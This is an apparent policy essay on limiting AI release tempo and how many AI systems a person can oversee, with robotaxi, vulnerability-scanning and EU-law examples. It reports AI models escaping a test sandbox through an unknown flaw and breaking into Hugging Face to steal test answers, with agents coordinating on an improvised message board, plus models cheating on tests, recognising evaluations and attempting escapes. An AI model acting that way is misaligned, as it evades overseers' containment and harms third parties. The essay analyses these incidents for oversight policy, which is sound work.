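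OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request. By late July, news reports described its main version, Sol, as newly released. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, and both companies asked for clearer, repeatable rules.

Within three days, outsiders found a weakness in Fable 5 that Anthropic's own testing had either missed or judged acceptable. This supports the companies' argument that some problems appear only in use. It is an even stronger argument for releasing in steps, because the same discovery among a few hundred users would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing the model worldwide. Trusted partners may not try to misuse a model as criminals would, so the first group of users should include people paid to attack it.

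Releasing a model in steps protects people only if a review can stop the next step. The reviewer needs a list of results that would block wider access, and enough time to test for them. If the developer announces the date of the full release in advance, the review is likely to become a formality. Steps are also useless if the developer publishes the model for download, because nobody can recall the copies.

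It is too early to say whether any of the three designs makes releases safer. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but without a measure of exposure, that count does not show whether models are becoming safer. Anthropic did report that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5% of test runs. A fair trial of a limit would compare rates like this one, and serious problems found after release, between models with long evaluations and models with short ones.

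### Would rivals keep going?

A company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that does not. Testers blamed OpenAI's hurry in 2025 partly on competition, including from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If careful companies fall behind, the least careful ones could end up with the most capable models.

The objection that limits help unrestricted rivals is much stronger against a ceiling on releases than against a minimum testing window. A window delays each model once. A company can train its next model while evaluators examine the current one, so with enough staff it can release just as often as before. A ceiling reduces the number of releases until the company hires more evaluators, and a rival without a ceiling could improve its products in the meantime.

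Companies also have more freedom under competition than the objection suggests. In 2025, xAI reported giving an outside evaluator more than five weeks with Grok 4, while OpenAI reported at most three weeks with GPT-5. Both figures are self-reported, but if they are roughly right, competition did not force every developer into the same short testing period.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, called Amodei's concerns a distraction but also said unsafe laboratories should shut. The White House then produced a document in which six companies, including these four, promised to "self-police".

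Such promises do little to solve the competitive problem, because each company still decides for itself whether it has done enough. A common legal minimum would solve it among companies that sell in the same market. It would not bind developers elsewhere, so a country that imposed one would lose some pace in exchange for better-tested models. With a window of 20 business days, that loss is about a month per model, which seems modest. The loss from a strict ceiling is harder to estimate and could be much larger.

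### AI systems as testers

If AI can do the work of evaluators, a fixed number of evaluator-days will soon be out of date. AI systems can already run tests, read long records of a model's actions and flag suspicious passages. They do not get tired, and a company can run thousands at once. In the example, cutting the human work per evaluation from 120 days to 60 would let the same team examine six releases a quarter instead of three.

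This is a good reason to revise a ceiling regularly, using measurements of how much human work an evaluation takes, but not to drop it. Laboratories that adopted slide-imaging machines used much of the time they saved to read more slides, and AI developers have a similar incentive to turn faster testing into more releases.

AI testers also help less with work that needs calendar time. They can shorten the search for known problems, but volunteers in a trial still work at human speed, and a developer still has to fix a model before anyone can test the fix. New tests may be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that models now score too highly on the existing tests, and that a harder hacking test would need secret software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each.

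A more serious difficulty is that models are becoming harder to test. Chan said they cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tried in the same setting. An AI tester built from a model similar to the one being tested might share its blind spots or even conceal its faults. Evaluators can check for this by planting known faults and counting how many the AI tester finds, but that is skilled human work and also takes time.

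### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused serious harm during testing. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could see the models' full ability.

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory. The models found a flaw in Artifactory that its makers did not know about, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a computer with internet access. They then worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and took the answers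 from its database.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack over several days in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI later admitted some early signals could have triggered a quicker response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

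A limit on releases would not have prevented this, because the prototype was not on its way to release. Longer testing could even have made a breach more likely, because each day that a company runs a powerful model with its safeguards off adds to the risk. Doubling the length of such tests roughly doubles the chance of an escape unless containment improves.

Tempo may still have contributed. The Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quoted Robinson calling such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". OpenAI's response fits this explanation, since the company introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". But the direct causes were an unknown software flaw and weak containment and monitoring, and a slower company could have had all of them. Robinson put culture ahead of specific rules.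 People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reported that he wanted laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He and others want outside testing to take place during training. The argument is convincing for models that can hack. It means that a review should come before a company runs a dangerous test or lets its staff use a model widely, as well as before release. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after most of the company could use the model, while xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they completed theirs first. California's law at least requires large developers to explain how they review risks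 before extensive internal use.

If a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger in OpenAI's existing policy, the company must halt development until it has suitable safeguards. Some experts said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models in the breach may have reached that level. OpenAI shut down the prototype, paused some other work and delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, called the response expensive and meaningful, and estimated that computing for the first investigation alone cost about $7 million.

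The rule took effect late because someone first had to recognise the danger. To apply earlier, a limit would have to be based on how many high-risk tests the available staff and containment can handle at once. If a company has enough trained people to monitor four such tests, a fifth should wait, whether or not the company plans to release the model to the public.

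## How many AI systems one person can oversee

One person can oversee many AI systems if each rarely needs help and takes little attention when it does. Robotaxi fleets now have up to about 43 vehicles for each remote worker on duty. That is usually enough staff, but it was too few in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut caused a surge of requests for help. People who check AI output have a similar problem, since AI now finds software flaws much faster than programmers repair them. European law will require effective human oversight of high-risk AI but does not limit how much one person may oversee.

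### Neglect time and attention

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure in 2003:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it going again. If a machine can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is 10, because the operator can help nine others before the first needs help again. If each machine needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is 4.

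In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood described how to measure the number of robots one person can control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in their search task with simulated robots, though Olsen and Wood suspected that the number depended heavily on the task. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model that they found more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

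The number of drones one person can oversee depends heavily on the kind of help they need. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots, and notes that giving one command to a whole group reduces the attention each robot needs. If a one-minute command serves ten drones, each drone takes 6 seconds of the operator's time, and with 9 minutes of neglect time the formula gives a fan-out of 91. If the drones instead develop different faults that take a minute each, fan-out falls back to 10. Under Part 107 of the US aviation regulations, a pilot needs a waiver from the FAA to fly more than one small civilian drone at a time.

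### Why the average fails

A fan-out of 10 leaves the operator no spare time and works only if the machines need help one at a time, but in practice requests bunch together. The table shows the effect when neglect time still averages 9 minutes and interaction time 1 minute, but both vary randomly (following exponential distributions) and independently for each machine.

| Machines per operator | Time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Machines stopped at any moment |
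|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 0.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 6.2 |

With ten machines, the operator is idle a sixth of the time, yet on average a quarter of the machines are stopped. How much this matters depends on where they stop. A warehouse robot can wait two minutes without harm, but a car in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

The wait is longer still if one event stops every machine. When ten machines stop together and each needs one minute, the last waits nine minutes, or 27 if each needs three.

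Low average workloads can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from tests of a single robot that ten would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American driverless vehicle companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate fan-out, only the ratio of vehicles to staff.

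Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to about 43 vehicles per worker. The company still treats its actual ratio as confidential. The other figures in the table come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which relayed a newsletter's account of two Chinese companies' earnings calls.

| Fleet | Vehicles per remote worker |
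|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 |
| Pony.ai | 20 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |

These ratios do not measure the same workload. When a situation is unclear, a Waymo car sends a question to a shared pool of remote staff, who usually answer within seconds. The car's software can reject their advice, and the staff do not monitor the cars. Zoox's staff also monitor the fleet, and Tesla's can drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour, which probably takes longer than answering a question. Waymo's figure also includes parked cars, so the number of cars on the road per worker is lower.

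The staff who help Waymo's cars could give each ride an average of at most 106 seconds, even if they never paused. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company provides about 400,000 rides in that time. This limit supports Waymo's claim that its cars drive themselves nearly all the time, but it also means the staff could not take over if many cars needed help at once.

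Companies also set their own limits on remote workers' hours. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The longer shift is not necessarily more tiring, because workloads at the two companies may differ greatly.

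### Few rules set a ratio

Markey's office found that no US federal standard governs remote assistance for driverless cars. According to the website Human Progress, China long required about one remote worker for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. The website attributes the rule partly to concern about taxi drivers' jobs, which is unrelated to how many cars one person can safely handle.

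Germany's road traffic act requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators who must deal with problems during a journey. Neither act specifies how many vehicles one person may oversee. In most places companies choose their own ratio and can change it without a waiver.

### San Francisco and Wuhan

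On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

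The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis, but probably counted some more than once, because only 829 were operating in the affected area at the height of the outage. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire itself.

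If 700 Waymo cars asked for help at once and 70 workers took 30 seconds over each request, the last cars would wait four and a half minutes. At two minutes per request, they would wait 18 minutes. A car that got its answer might then reach another dark junction and ask again. To answer all 700 at once, Waymo would need ten times as many people on duty, and nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day.

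Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request goes to whichever staff member is free. Waymo declined to tell a transport commission how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

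Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer confirmation requests. This increases neglect time and is much cheaper than hiring for a rare emergency. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and with fewer of them, the cars make more decisions without a second check. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers' answers differed from what the cars would have done, which Waymo has not published.

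More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some in the middle lanes of fast roads, according to police and media accounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but one passenger waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. If that is right, extra remote workers could not have restarted the cars, though they might have answered passengers sooner.

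Baidu had not disclosed the cause when it resumed limited service in Wuhan's outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance on their own. This requirement would address both stoppages better than a staffing ratio.

Neither event shows that a high ratio makes cars crash more. Waymo reported in its letter to Markey that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The ratio mainly affects how long a stopped car stays stopped. Remote workers can also give bad advice even when there are enough of them. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

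### Reviewing code, actions and decisions

Fan-out applies less neatly to people who review an AI system's output. Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes and a programmer needs 10 minutes to check the result. The programmer can keep up with four agents. If a faster model does the same task in 10 minutes and checking takes as long as before, the programmer can keep up with only two. In both cases the programmer can check six pieces of work an hour. A limit on the amount of code per reviewer would therefore not have to change with every new model, as a limit on the number of agents would.

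Companies can use software to flag agents' suspicious actions for review, but when harmful actions are rare, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. A reviewer then gets about 209 alarms a day, of which 200 are false. Checking them at two minutes each takes about seven hours.

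If the agents' output doubles, the same reviewer needs 14 hours or has to spend one minute on each alarm. After 20 false alarms in a row, it is also tempting to assume the next one is false. This kind of pressure led cervical screeners who sped up to do fewer full checks. The same could happen to someone reviewing flagged loan applications or benefit claims, who can agree with the software in one click but has to explain any disagreement.

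Exaggerated alarms make it harder to decide what to check first, because an "urgent" label hardly helps anyone choose when nine in ten reports carry it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for software flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The AI rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the people responsible for the software gave those ratings to 51.3%.

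### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software, including open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

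The figure of 217 understates the number of flaws repaired. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic's dashboard shows maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, including those 217. The table combines his figures with Garrity's and those in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The "reported" row adds the flaws marked fixed to those still open.

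| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,298 | 5,083 | +2,785 |
| Fix released, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |

Over these eight weeks, maintainers received about 350 reports and released about 26 fixes each week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, many reports were recent, and some do not need a fix. The figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products.

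The danger of the backlog is less clear. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two. The low number so far is reassuring, but anyone who later finds an unrepaired flaw can still use it.

Checking a report takes time even when there is no flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have judged 25 of 34 reports so far. They rejected 19, about three-quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard shows that 94.2% of findings checked by outside security firms were real. That rate covers only about a sixth of all findings, and Anthropic counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Curl is only one project, and reports to other projects may be better.

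Anthropic's own tempo limit is a policy of pacing submissions to what maintainers can handle, although it sets no number. By May, some maintainers had already asked it to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Anthropic's human reviewers were a bottleneck too. By October they had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws from its open-source scanner, and the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them in bulk. Those projects chose the extra load, but the arrangement moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

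Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that confirms each flaw before reporting it. By his own count, 80% of its 120 findings now have fixes. The projects may have been easier to repair, but the comparison suggests judging such programmes by how many flaws people fix.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

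Neither article limits how many systems or decisions one person may oversee, or sets a minimum time for each. The closest thing to a staffing number is a rule that at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. The same two people could still have hundreds of matches to check in a day.

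The general wording could still restrict workloads. Someone with five seconds for each job application can hardly understand, question and reverse an AI system's recommendation, so a regulator could argue that the oversight is not effective. The requirement would be easier to enforce if the organisation had to record how many cases each person handled and how often that person disagreed with the system. A low rate of disagreement would not prove that someone was careless, because the system might be right, but it would help the regulator decide where to investigate.

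An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Counting systems, minutes or errors

A limit on oversight could count systems, minutes of attention or mistakes. The numbers in the table are only examples.

| What the limit counts | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
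|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | At most 20 vehicles per remote worker | Easy to check | Ignores how often each vehicle needs help |
| Minutes of attention | At least 2 minutes per flagged action | Follows the volume of work | A case can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Errors | Reviewers miss at most 10% of planted faults | Measures whether the check works | Needs many tests and reacts late |

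A limit on the number of systems suits work in which any system may suddenly need a person. It is also the easiest limit to evade, since a company can combine several AI agents under one name and count them as one. For reviewing code or decisions, it is better to limit workload by minutes of attention, much as the slide-counting rule gives a full review more weight than a quick one. The minutes assigned to each review should be based on timing careful reviewers, and should be updated when the work gets harder.

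Measuring errors is the most direct approach, but small tests are unreliable. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults and the limit is 10%. In a test with 20 planted faults, that reviewer would pass about one time in five. With 100 planted faults, the chance of passing is below 1%. Pooling the results of reviewers who do the same work gives a useful answer sooner but can hide one person who is struggling.

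Each of these limits needs a rule for what happens when the work exceeds it. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis turns a limit on staff workload into a limit on operating tempo. It would help in a storm that builds over an hour, but less in a sudden power cut, when the cars are already on the road. A software team could similarly pause its agents when the review queue exceeds a day's work.

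### When AI does the monitoring

Some people argue that limits on how many AI systems one person can oversee will soon be obsolete because AI can monitor other AI. The argument is strong, since software can read every action, while even a perfect human reviewer could read only a small share of what a large fleet of agents does. A fixed limit of three systems per person would then prevent useful work without making oversight much better.

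Automation tends to remove the easy cases first. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at the robotaxi company Motional concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because the cars handle most of these themselves. If the cases that remain are harder, each takes a person longer. Suppose the time a machine can work alone rises tenfold, from 9 minutes to 90, while the time a person spends on each interaction rises from 1 minute to 5. The number of machines one person can oversee then rises only from 10 to 19.

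People also have to check what the monitor misses, but random sampling works poorly when errors are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions, one harmful action gets past the monitor each day. Someone who reads 300 of the unflagged actions has about a 3% chance of finding it. Planting faults is a quicker way to check, provided they resemble real ones.

Some decisions, such as deleting a company's records or sending a large payment, should still wait for a person however good the monitor is, because they are hard to undo. The number of these decisions and the time a person needs for each are a better basis for staffing than the number of AI systems. Staff also need to rehearse for the monitor failing or every system needing help at once. Waymo's cars had handled smaller power cuts without serious trouble, so that experience gave little warning of how long the queue of requests for help could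 become.
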